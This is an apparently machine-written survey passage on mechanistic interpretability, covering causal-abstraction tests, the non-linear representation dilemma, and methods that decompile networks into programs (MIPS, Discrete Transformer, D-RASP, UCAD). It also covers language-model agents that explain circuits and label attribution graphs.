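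This is a good objection to the test as the reply describes it, but it holds only if the remaining direction is not rescaled. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales that direction to length 1, which they say makes the apparent illusion larger. In the toy network, a swap along the rescaled direction gives the full answer of 5 for both the third unit and the dormant pathway. Both directions therefore pass the test with rescaling, so the example can't show that the test wrongly rejects the good one.

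Their second objection is stronger. In the MLP experiment on IOI, IIA was between 0% and 4.2%, while GPT-2 got 91.6% of the original sentences right. The swaps reduced the model's preference for the right name but hardly ever changed its answer. By the usual standard for DAS, the experiment failed to find the variable, so nobody following that standard would have been misled.

The low score weakens the evidence that dormant pathways cause false matches in practice, but such matches remain possible, since the toy network gives a perfect score through a unit it never uses. Wu and colleagues would regard such a case as an interesting fact about the network's hidden structure. That seems reasonable for learning how someone could control the network, but to explain its ordinary behaviour, researchers also need to check that the pathway is active when nobody intervenes.

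### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

DAS restricts the alignment map to rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any reversible function, however complicated. They prove that the test then becomes empty, given five premises:

1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of written text.
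2. Two different inputs never produce identical activations in any layer, so no information about the input is lost.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, there are plenty of activations that would make the rest of the network give that answer.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place in the right order, with some room left over.
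5. The network solves the task.

It follows that every algorithm that solves the task matches the network perfectly under some map, as judged by interchange interventions.

The proof constructs the map. By the second premise, the activations in a layer identify the input, so a complicated enough map can relabel them with any fact about the input, including the value of any variable in any algorithm. A swap then combines a label from the source with labels from the base. If this combination doesn't correspond to an ordinary input, we can define the map to translate it back into any activations we like. By the third premise, some activations produce the answer the algorithm predicts. Because the inputs can be numbered, there are enough of these activations to give each combination its own.

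In the addition example, one map would turn the mixture of (4, 5, 1) and (1, 2, 3) into activations that lead to 12, the answer required if *S* = *a* + *b*. Another map would turn a similar mixture into activations that lead to 7, the answer required by a rival algorithm that first computes *b* + *c*. Both algorithms would score 100% on the same network, because each map is in effect a lookup table of the answers its algorithm predicts.

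It is hard to avoid the conclusion by rejecting the premises. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second premise almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle for models with very large vocabularies, but they cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so the team also tried to train one. On a version of IOI, the algorithm's single variable recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. With flexible non-linear maps, IIA was perfect on language models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models can't do the task, so the fifth premise doesn't hold for them. Training did not always find a match. In the network that compares objects, IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map when the algorithm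 stored only the first object.

### Which maps should count?

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps such as rotations, which can't act as lookup tables of this kind. In the IOI experiment on the largest model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible maps scored almost perfectly from the start of training.

The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information in linear subspaces. This is plausible because heads and MLP layers first multiply their input by a weight matrix, which makes information in a linear subspace easy for them to use. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence of exceptions, such as models that represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A rotation could miss an algorithm that uses such variables. Linear maps can also find some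 structure by chance. Geiger and colleagues raised IIA above chance on untrained networks when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

Another restriction is to require the map to work on new inputs. The names in those inputs must also be new, because the flexible maps had already passed a test on unseen sentences that reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, the maps failed on the random model, but on the trained model a non-linear map still scored perfectly and a linear one did fairly well. This restriction is better justified, because an explanation of how a network handles names should apply to names that weren't used to fit it. It also doesn't require researchers to assume in advance how the network stores information. However, the theorem is about a map that covers every possible input, so passing such a test is evidence against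 a lookup table but not proof.

Researchers could also prefer simpler maps. As the model trained, simpler and simpler non-linear maps were enough for a perfect score, which suggests that the complexity needed is informative. But it is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Researchers who train probes have debated this trade-off for years without settling it, and Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice must depend on the case.

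One could forbid swaps that create activations no ordinary input would produce. This would block both the proof, which relies on such activations, and the dormant pathway in the toy network. But it would also rule out the correct swap in that network, because changing only the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), while every ordinary input gives the first and third units the same value. Most useful interventions create some unusual combination of activations, so a workable rule would need a limit on how unusual a combination can be.

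For now, a reasonable standard is to start with a linear map, test it on inputs with new names, numbers or wording, and repeat the procedure on an untrained copy of the network. The Alpaca study did all of this. If only a non-linear map works, the result needs stronger evidence from new inputs.

### Someone still has to propose the algorithm

According to Sutter and colleagues, a later method called HyperDAS uses a second network to automate the search for where a variable is stored. But like DAS and Boundless DAS, it still needs a person to supply the variables and the rules that connect them.

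A poor result is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in the Alpaca study that a failed search doesn't show that the structure is missing, because the network may store the variables non-linearly or follow an algorithm nobody thought to test. A good result is also hard to interpret, because several algorithms can pass the same test, as Méloux and colleagues found.

The four candidate algorithms for Alpaca were easy to write down because people know how to check whether a price falls within a range. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* makes the same point about two-digit addition, but tries to learn the variables and their connections from the network's activations instead of relying on people to propose them.

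## Recovering an algorithm nobody proposed

Researchers can choose a language for writing algorithms and then search for a program in it that matches the network, without proposing an algorithm themselves. They still have to assume what form the algorithm takes, but not what its steps are.

### Turning recurrent networks into code

The easiest networks to translate are small ones that read a sequence one item at a time. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, a method that turns these recurrent networks into Python programs. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state *h*, which it updates with each new input *x* before producing an output *y*:

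*h*ᵢ = *f*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *x*ᵢ)

*y*ᵢ = *g*(*h*ᵢ).

When the inputs are bits or whole numbers, the hidden states often fall into tight clusters. Labelling the clusters turns *f* and *g* into lookup tables, and a short formula may reproduce each table. MIPS works in four steps:

1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest one found that does the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that gives the same outputs. Many sets of weights are equivalent in this way, and training usually ends at a messy one.
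3. Label the hidden states. For whole numbers, look for even spacing. The values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, plus 0.2. For bits, try every way of labelling the clusters and keep the one that gives the shortest program.
4. Search for a short formula that fits each lookup table.

On binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which MIPS converted into two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. At each step, the program adds the carry to the two input digits, outputs 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than 1. This is ordinary column addition, which MIPS recovered without being given the carry rule. Michaud and colleagues then used verification software to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

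For a network that adds up the last five numbers, MIPS without the second step produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483. With that step, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo failed. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's newest models, solved 30 by writing programs from example inputs and outputs. MIPS builds its program from the network's hidden states, so the program also describes how the network does the task, while a program written from examples only shows one way to do it.

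### A transformer built to be read

Transformers are harder to translate because their components all add to the same residual stream. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by redesigning the network. In its Discrete Transformer, the stream is a list of separate numbers, and each component appends its result to the list. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. The MLP layers consist of small units that each take two numbers from the list and return one.

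Each component starts training with a blend of possible inputs. A temperature setting gradually falls from 10 to 0.1, which pushes the component towards a single choice. After training, the method tests whether each head always copies from a fixed distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest value in a window. Standard formula-fitting software finds an expression for each MLP unit. The method then works backwards from the output, replacing each entry with the rule that produced it.

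One network learned to report whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. The extracted code had untidy coefficients such as −0.41 and 3.57, but algebra software reduced it to

*y*ₜ = *x*ₜ + *x*ₜ₋₁ − 2*x*ₜ*x*ₜ₋₁,

which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely matched five tasks that involve fractions, such as a moving average, which MIPS can't handle.

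The algorithm a network learns depends on which components its design includes. To find the larger of the last two numbers, the network normally used its MLP units to compute *x*ₜ₋₁ + max(0, *x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁). After Zhang and colleagues removed those units, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number directly. Controlling the design this way is useful to someone who wants a particular kind of program, but neither program shows what an ordinary transformer would have learned.

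### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translate transformers with a standard design and standard training. RASP is a programming language from 2021 whose instructions mirror the parts of a transformer. Their version, D-RASP, has four main instructions:

| Instruction | What it does | Part of the transformer |
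|---|---|---|
| Select | Scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one | Queries and keys of an attention head |
| Aggregate | Turns the scores into weights and averages a variable over those positions | The information an attention head moves |
| Element-wise operation | Applies a function at each position separately | MLP layer |
| Project | Turns a variable into scores for the next token | Output step |

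A program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the token or position.

The first step rewrites the whole network in this language. At the start, the residual stream at position *i* is *E t*ᵢ + *P p*ᵢ, where *t*ᵢ and *p*ᵢ are the token and position variables and *E* and *P* are matrices of learned weights. If *M* combines a head's query and key weights, the head's score for looking from position *i* to position *s* is

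(*E t*ᵢ + *P p*ᵢ)ᵀ *M* (*E t*ₛ + *P p*ₛ).

Multiplying this out gives four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each becomes one select instruction. The first term is *t*ᵢᵀ(*E*ᵀ*M E*)*t*ₛ. The matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so its entries show how strongly each token attends to every other token. The network's own coordinates, of which there may be 256, have no such built-in meaning.

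The same expansion works in later layers, where each route that information can take through the network gets its own variable. LayerNorm gets in the way, though, because the amount it divides the stream by depends on all the terms at once. The method therefore assumes that a fixed multiplier can replace this division:

(*x* − mean) / (standard deviation) × *γ* + *β* → (*x* − mean) × *γ*′ + *β*.

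Here *γ* and *β* are the network's learned weights and *γ*′ is the new multiplier. This is the linear layer-norm assumption. Huang and colleagues prove that if this assumption holds exactly, the D-RASP program gives the same outputs as the transformer. In practice, they train the multipliers and check how closely the outputs agree.

The full program is usually too long to read. A transformer with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, but one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616 lines. The program grows this quickly because each extra layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and every head needs a select instruction for each pair of variables.

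### Cutting the program down

The second step looks for a small part of the program that behaves like the whole network. Writing out 16 million lines first would be wasteful, so the search works in three stages and expands only what survives:

1. Remove connections between components by training masks, much as Edge Pruning does, except that a removed connection carries a learned constant.
2. Expand the surviving connections into separate routes through the network and prune those. Where possible, split each MLP into functions that take a single variable, and retrain these functions to reproduce the network's outputs.
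3. Expand each head's score into separate select instructions, as in the four-term sum, and prune those.

The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with named primitives from a library. For example, a matrix with large values only on its diagonal means "attend to the same token", while a diagonal shifted by one place can mean "attend to the previous position". A primitive stays only if the program still agrees closely enough with the network. If no primitive fits a matrix, the method pushes the entries towards zero and whole numbers to make the matrix easier to read.

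Huang and colleagues count a translation as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, the two must match at every position that counted in training. The successful programs agreed with their networks on about 95% of inputs on average.

### What the programs do

One task was to find the most frequent character in a string. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line programs for this task both shrank to the same three lines:

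1. Average the token variable over all the positions so far, with equal weights.
2. Use the result as the scores for the next token.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities.

For the string "b a b c", the average is 1/2 for "b" and 1/4 each for "a" and "c", ignoring the markers that begin and end the string. The highest score goes to "b", the right answer.

Another network learned to copy a list in which no number appears twice. Its program records, at each position, which token came just before. It then finds the position whose previous token matches the current token, and outputs the token at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, the program outputs 6, because 6 follows 23 in the original list. Separate rules handle the first number and the end of the list. Researchers had already found this induction mechanism by hand in language models, but here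 the search recovered it without anyone suggesting it.

The program for nested brackets up to four deep is less obvious. It has to check that fewer than four brackets are unclosed before allowing another opening one, but averaging gives it only the share of each symbol in the string. The marker at the start of the string occurs once, so the program can use its share as the unit for counting brackets. It allows another opening bracket only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the marker's share.

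These programs have an advantage over ordinary circuits because one instruction applies at every position. In the copying task, the number that matters could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit tied to particular positions would need a connection from each of them. The program needs only one select instruction, whatever the length of the list.

Naming is less automatic than pruning. In the published programs, primitives replaced only 34% of select instructions, 30% of project instructions and 19% of MLP operations. People have to interpret the rest from charts of the matrices or from sample inputs and outputs. This can still work well. The program for sorting numbers uses no primitives, but its charts show a head attending to the smallest number larger than the current one.

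### Which transformers have a short program

Huang and colleagues expected the method to work mainly on networks that length-generalise, meaning they still do the task on inputs longer than those in training. Earlier theoretical work had linked this ability to short RASP programs. The team trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of up to 150, and required at least 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

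On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised to inputs longer than those it was trained on. The method recovered a program for each of these eight tasks but not for the other three, which were parity, binary addition, and copying strings with repeated symbols. The remaining 17 tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as correctly nested brackets. Networks generalised to longer inputs on 14 of these languages, and the method recovered programs for nine of the 14 and none of the other three.

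The failures are weaker evidence than they look, because some of these networks had not learned their task even at the trained lengths. The addition network, for example, got only 50% of short inputs right. Comparisons between networks trained on the same task are more convincing. For copying unique numbers, a two-layer network length-generalised, and the method recovered a program from it. A four-layer network copied short lists perfectly but got only 8.3% of the lists between 51 and 100 tokens right, and the method failed on it.

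These failures also somewhat reduce the worry that training masks can build a mechanism the network doesn't use. If the masks and learned constants could produce a short program for any network, they should have produced one here too.

The link between length generalisation and yielding a program is imperfect. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting points on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On one copying task, all ten length-generalised but only seven yielded programs. On a task with three interleaved sequences, none length-generalised, yet two yielded programs. When the method succeeded, networks trained on the same task often yielded similar programs. On the task of finding the most frequent character, pruning the ten networks produced seven different graphs, but all ten networks yielded the same program.

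All these networks were small, with at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a short RASP program could describe a whole language model, although one might describe how the model does a particular task.

### Learning the variables without a programming language

UCAD, the method in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, tries to learn a small causal model underlying a network's neuron activations, without using a programming language. It records these activations both in normal runs and when researchers set one neuron by hand.

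The main assumption is that neurons influence one another through a few hidden variables, called latent factors. Let *A* be a table with a 1 wherever neuron *i* influences neuron *j*. The assumption says that two much smaller tables can generate *A*:

*A*ᵢⱼ = 1 if, for some factor *k*, *Q*ᵢₖ = 1 and *R*ⱼₖ = 1.

*Q* lists which neurons feed each factor, and *R* lists which neurons each factor feeds. *A* has low rank because there are fewer factors than neurons. If this structure is correct, the model over the factors is provably a causal abstraction of the model over the neurons. Intervening on a neuron then corresponds to changing the rule for each factor that neuron feeds.

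There may be several ways to divide *A* into factors. To rule this out, the theory requires every factor to have two kinds of anchor: a neuron that feeds only that factor, and a neuron that only that factor feeds. Suppose factor F feeds neurons 5 and 6, while factor G feeds neurons 6 and 7. Neuron 1 feeds only F, neuron 2 feeds only G, and neuron 3 feeds both. The table then shows these influences:

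| Neuron | Neurons it influences |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6 |
| 2 | 6, 7 |
| 3 | 5, 6, 7 |

The lists for neurons 1 and 2 are minimal, since neither contains another neuron's whole list, and they show exactly what each factor feeds. Without those two neurons, we would see only the list for neuron 3, which a single factor could explain equally well. Neurons 5 and 7 are the anchors on the other side. We don't need to know in advance which neurons are anchors. If every factor has both kinds of anchor, the division is unique apart from the order of the factors.

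The anchors determine how the factors connect but not what values they take. For instance, a factor could store a number or its double, as long as later rules adjusted for the difference. The team proves that if the rules that compute the factors are linear, the factors' values are fixed apart from a scale and an offset.

UCAD finds the factors by training a model to predict each neuron from the factors that feed it. The training also penalises complicated graphs, missing anchors and connections that run backwards through the network.

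The team first tested UCAD on artificial data with known factors. In the cases where theory allows recovery up to scale and offset, the learned and true factors had an average correlation of 0.83. When the team randomly mixed the true or the learned factors, the correlation was still between 0.58 and 0.70, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. When all the rules were non-linear, the average correlation between learned and true factors fell to 0.63. A measure that also detects curved relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79 in those cases.

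### Divisibility by six

The test on real networks used a task with an obvious algorithm: deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. People can do this by checking that the last digit is even, which means the number is divisible by 2, and that the digits add up to a multiple of 3, which means it is divisible by 3. The team trained five networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, on numbers below a million, and gave UCAD three factors to learn.

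One factor clearly tracked whether the number was even, with an average correlation of 0.80. The rest of the algorithm was much harder to find:

| Property of the number | Best correlation with a factor | Best score on the flexible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Divisible by 3 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Divisible by 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Sum of the digits | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Divisible by 5 (irrelevant) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

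The correlation with divisibility by 6 is not strong evidence that a factor represents the answer. Every multiple of 6 is even, so a factor that tracked only evenness would have a correlation of about 0.45 with divisibility by 6. The sum of the digits did barely better than divisibility by 5, which is irrelevant to the task.

UCAD may have missed the check for divisibility by 3, or the networks may not have made it in the expected way. The team suggests the networks could have learned a shortcut that works only up to a million. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. UCAD didn't need anyone to propose an algorithm, but after the search the team still had to interpret the factors by comparing them with properties that people had thought of.

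### What a failed search means

Each method can return only the kind of algorithm it assumes.

| Method | What it assumes | What it searches |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS | Hidden states stand for bits or whole numbers | Network sizes, labels for the states, formulas |
| Discrete Transformer | Simple copying and two-input functions are enough | Connections during training, then formulas |
| D-RASP | A fixed multiplier can replace each LayerNorm division, and few instructions matter | Parts of the full program, then matching primitives |
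| UCAD | A known number of factors, each with anchors, carries all influence between neurons | Connections and rules for the factors |

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS only on tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so a failure never means that the network can't do the task. Some failures were near misses. In one, noise put a few wrong numbers in the lookup table, and the formula search failed even though a person could still see the pattern. On tasks where the correct output is the most common number so far, the networks stored information as continuous values, which MIPS can't represent. A short algorithm can solve these tasks by keeping a count of each number.

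Restrictions on the Discrete Transformer can also cause failures. A network whose MLP units took two inputs failed to compute the parity of the last three bits, while one whose units took three inputs was nearly exact. Tasks that combine information from many positions may require more layers as the input gets longer, so a failure with one or two layers reveals little.

Huang and colleagues attribute their method's failures on transformers that don't length-generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on tangled shortcuts. A further test partly supports this explanation. They took six networks that did well on short inputs and badly on long ones, and searched for programs that matched them only on short inputs. The search succeeded for three. Those three had a simple enough procedure at the lengths they had trained on, but the original search missed it because it also had to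 match their mistakes on longer inputs. The method still found no short program for the other three.

The failures on networks that do length-generalise need a different explanation. For all five of those formal languages, replacing the LayerNorm division changed the network's behaviour too much. One of the five was brackets nested up to three deep. The method found programs for depths of two, four and twelve, so a short program for depth three almost certainly exists, though this network may not use it. For another of the five, theory predicts that no program exists in a closely related version of RASP, so the version the method uses may also be too limited to express one.

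UCAD's failures are the hardest to recognise, because the search can return factors even when its assumptions are false. The theory requires the right number of factors, which researchers don't know for a real network, and the team has not yet worked out what happens when the number is wrong. A useful next test, which the team leaves to future work, would be to change a learned factor and see whether the network's answer changes as predicted.

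## Language-model agents as explainers

Most of the searches so far end with something a person must interpret, such as a list of heads, a graph of features or a set of learned factors. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 for a simple version of this interpretation, writing a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The project scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activations, and the vast majority scored poorly.

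Explaining a circuit is harder than explaining a single feature, because each part's role depends on the other parts and establishing that role usually requires interventions. Researchers have therefore turned to agents, which are language models that can run code or use other tools and choose their next step based on the results. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) runs repeated experiments to explain single features, and other agents now try to explain whole circuits.

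### A loop of guesses and tests

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, present an agent called HyVE. It receives a circuit and some examples of the network's inputs and outputs, and takes the components one at a time:

1. Write and run code that records what the component does, without changing anything.
2. Propose a role for the component.
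3. Plan an intervention, and state what result to expect if the proposal is right.
4. Write and run the code for it, with up to five attempts.
5. Accept or reject the proposal. An ambiguous result should count as a rejection. After a rejection, return to step 2, for up to three proposals in total.

The agent then gives each component one of five tags: indicator (detects a property), aggregator (summarises several positions), router (copies between positions), mapper (transforms a value) or combiner (merges several values). It also describes each component in a sentence and describes the task the whole circuit performs.

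The test set has 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Researchers built these networks from programs, so the right answers are known. Khan and colleagues left out two indirect object identification (IOI) networks because the agents might remember the published circuit.

One network outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so "c, x, a" gives 0, 1/2, 1/3. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, HyVE found that the first MLP layer's output for "x" was very different from its output for other letters, and proposed that the layer detects "x". It then replaced the layer's output for "x" with its output for another letter. This had about 97% of the effect expected from changing the "x" itself, and the reverse replacement had about 99%.

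The network's other component, an attention head, was harder to describe. The head averages the "x" signal equally over all positions so far. One agent described the averaging correctly but added that the head attends mostly to "x" tokens. That can't be right, because giving "x" double weight would change the last answer from 1/3 to 1/2. One plan for testing this head was to ablate it and check whether the running share became less accurate. That would happen under either description, so the test couldn't have revealed the mistake.

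### Good guesses and incomplete tests

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions and accounts of the task. The lower of the two grades counted, so neither model could raise its own score by grading its own work too highly. Human raters scored the test plans for 17 components on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Correct tags | Description score (0–1) | Correct account of the task | Code runs without errors | Test-plan score (0–2) |
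|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 1.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | 0.71 |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look. All the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and all the other components are MLP layers, so calling every head an aggregator and every MLP layer a mapper would get 64% of the tags right without any experiments. The description scores are more informative, and none is above 0.59.

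The agents rarely struggled to propose a sensible role, but they had more trouble testing their hypotheses. For each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses followed fully from what the agent had observed, compared with 7 of 17 for Qwen. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but nearly half of its code runs failed. Claude's code usually ran, but its plans often tested only part of the hypothesis. The plan scores are somewhat subjective, since the two raters agreed much less about plans than about final descriptions.

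Many of the code errors were mundane, such as wrongly shaped arrays, misused library functions and miscounted token positions. Better tools could prevent many of them, and stronger models have come out since. Incomplete test plans are a more serious problem because the code runs and the result looks like confirmation.

Agents can often reach the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation steps, the share of tasks described correctly fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. They also tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks with no prescribed procedure. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same model (77%), although its component descriptions were worse. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 others it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the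 task from the examples without loading the network.

The team also tested HyVE on ten components from a circuit that Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model, uses to add three numbers. Four of them have outputs that seem to contain the answer, but removing them hardly affects accuracy. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct, three partly correct and one wrong. Gemini had the highest description score on the small networks, but here it got seven of the ten wrong, often because it inferred that any component whose output pointed to the answer was helping to produce it. The sample is small, but it shows that success on networks built for testing doesn't guarantee success on naturally trained ones.

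Claude revised one of its explanations after testing it. It first proposed that a certain head mainly carried the third number, but ablating that head had no effect. It then proposed that the head was a backup for two others. When it ablated all three together, accuracy was much lower than with only the other two ablated, which supported the second explanation.

### Why published circuits are a weak yardstick

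For naturally trained models, there is no program to check an agent's explanation against, so the obvious test is whether the agent can reproduce what human researchers found. Haklay and colleagues tried this on six published circuit analyses and concluded that such comparisons can be badly misleading.

The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, receives 20 prompts and one component to explain. It can inspect attention, patch activations and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token. In each round it reads the latest results, writes several hypotheses and designs experiments to distinguish between them, often with new prompts. For example, it tested whether one of the Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit behaved the same way when "talked" replaced "gave". The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, over four or five rounds. Claude then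 grouped components with similar roles, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched.

The explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. But the agent did no better overall than a one-shot version, in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered immediately. The comparison doesn't measure how well the agent designs experiments, and there are several other reasons to treat agreement as weak evidence.

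An agent may recall a published circuit from its training instead of working it out from the experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any results, it listed the heads by layer and number. It correctly identified the Name Mover, S-Inhibition and Induction Heads but included two wrong heads among the Duplicate Token Heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's recall would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and its explanations were imperfect.

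To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team mixed the experimental results with scrambled copies. Accuracy on IOI hardly changed until the scrambled part made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell sharply, so Claude was using the evidence at least in part. Its steady performance at lower noise levels could come from memory or from patterns still visible through the noise.

Guessing is also a problem. Without seeing any results, Claude could guess roughly how a model tracks which object is in which box. The few circuits with published explanations mostly perform simple tasks, so there aren't many plausible answers to choose from.

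The published account can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues found that, in 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head more accurately could score lower because its description didn't match the published label.

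### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues propose a measure that needs no human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, and separately the value and output weights, which determine what it writes. The distance between heads *h*₁ and *h*₂ is

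*d*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½(√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV),

where each JSD (Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence) measures how far one of these swaps changes the next-token probabilities.

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score measures this for each head as (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. The average over all heads ranges from −1 to 1.

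On IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's groups averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. Across five circuits, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, so even expert groupings are not very distinct by this measure. Groupings with higher scores tended to match the published ones more closely in four of the circuits, but score and agreement were almost unrelated for IOI in Pythia-160M.

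Runs of the same agent can differ a lot, and the measure is useful for choosing between them. But it covers only attention heads, and it evaluates the groups without checking their descriptions. An agent could group the Name Movers perfectly, describe all of them wrongly and still get a high score.

### Labelling attribution graphs

Attribution graphs also need explaining. Grouping and labelling the features of one graph by hand can take one to two hours. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses GPT-5 mini instead. The model describes each feature based on five passages that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. The model then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others to groups in batches, and merges or drops groups that don't help. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

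The main test used 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B that people had already annotated. Given a group's description, a language model had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. It succeeded 81% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups when they covered only the top 50 features, and 67% of the time for the human-made groups. When it had to pick out passages that activate the group's features, it scored 82% for both. The feature-description test somewhat favours GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups by comparing descriptions of the same kind.

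Patel and colleagues also tried 100 questions like the one about the capital of the state containing Dallas. For 97 of them, GPT-5 mini produced a group for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these groups generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling their activations made it more likely.

The result was much worse for arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues had found that a model adds numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the total. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of GPT-5 mini's 1,885 labels named any arithmetic mechanism. Most named digits or symbols in the prompt. Yet in a sample of these graphs, the model picked the right feature 87% of the time. A group can therefore score well because its members are similar, even if its label doesn't explain how the network adds.

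*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons that are influenced by the same words in the prompt and have similar effects on the possible answers. One model then writes candidate descriptions of each group, and another scores them by using them to predict these influences and effects. On hand-made groups for the Dallas question, the best of 20 machine-written descriptions predicted the influence of the prompt's words about as well as a human expert's descriptions (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78). They predicted effects on the answer better than the expert's did (0.81 against 0.65), though the expert was not given 20 attempts.

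The groups ADAG found by itself also passed some causal checks. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect on the top answers when switched off alone, so their labels have less support. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, researchers often don't check automatic labels with interventions.

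### What an agent adds to the search

Agents produce candidate explanations cheaply, with HyVE costing between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit on the three commercial models. This could help with the what-then-where strategy, which depends on a supply of candidate algorithms. Agents can also look for behaviour that nobody had thought to study. Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini annotate 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, used another model to pick out ten, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma-2-2B continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". The model may have been planning ahead, but the team didn't test this with an intervention.

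Whoever proposes an explanation, it should predict the result of an intervention, preferably one for which rival explanations predict a different result. Agents can easily generate many candidate explanations, and some wrong ones will pass by luck, so it is more important to test them on prompts that weren't used in the search. If a wrong explanation has a 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong explanations passes is 64%. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, who could then see how many candidates the agent tried before one passed.

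## How hard the search is

GPT-2 small's graph has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, and even the small ones are far too numerous to try. For the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, and there are about 10²¹⁰ ways to choose that many. Researchers also have to choose features or algorithms. A search for short programs can become very large too, since a four-layer transformer can expand to 16 million lines of code.

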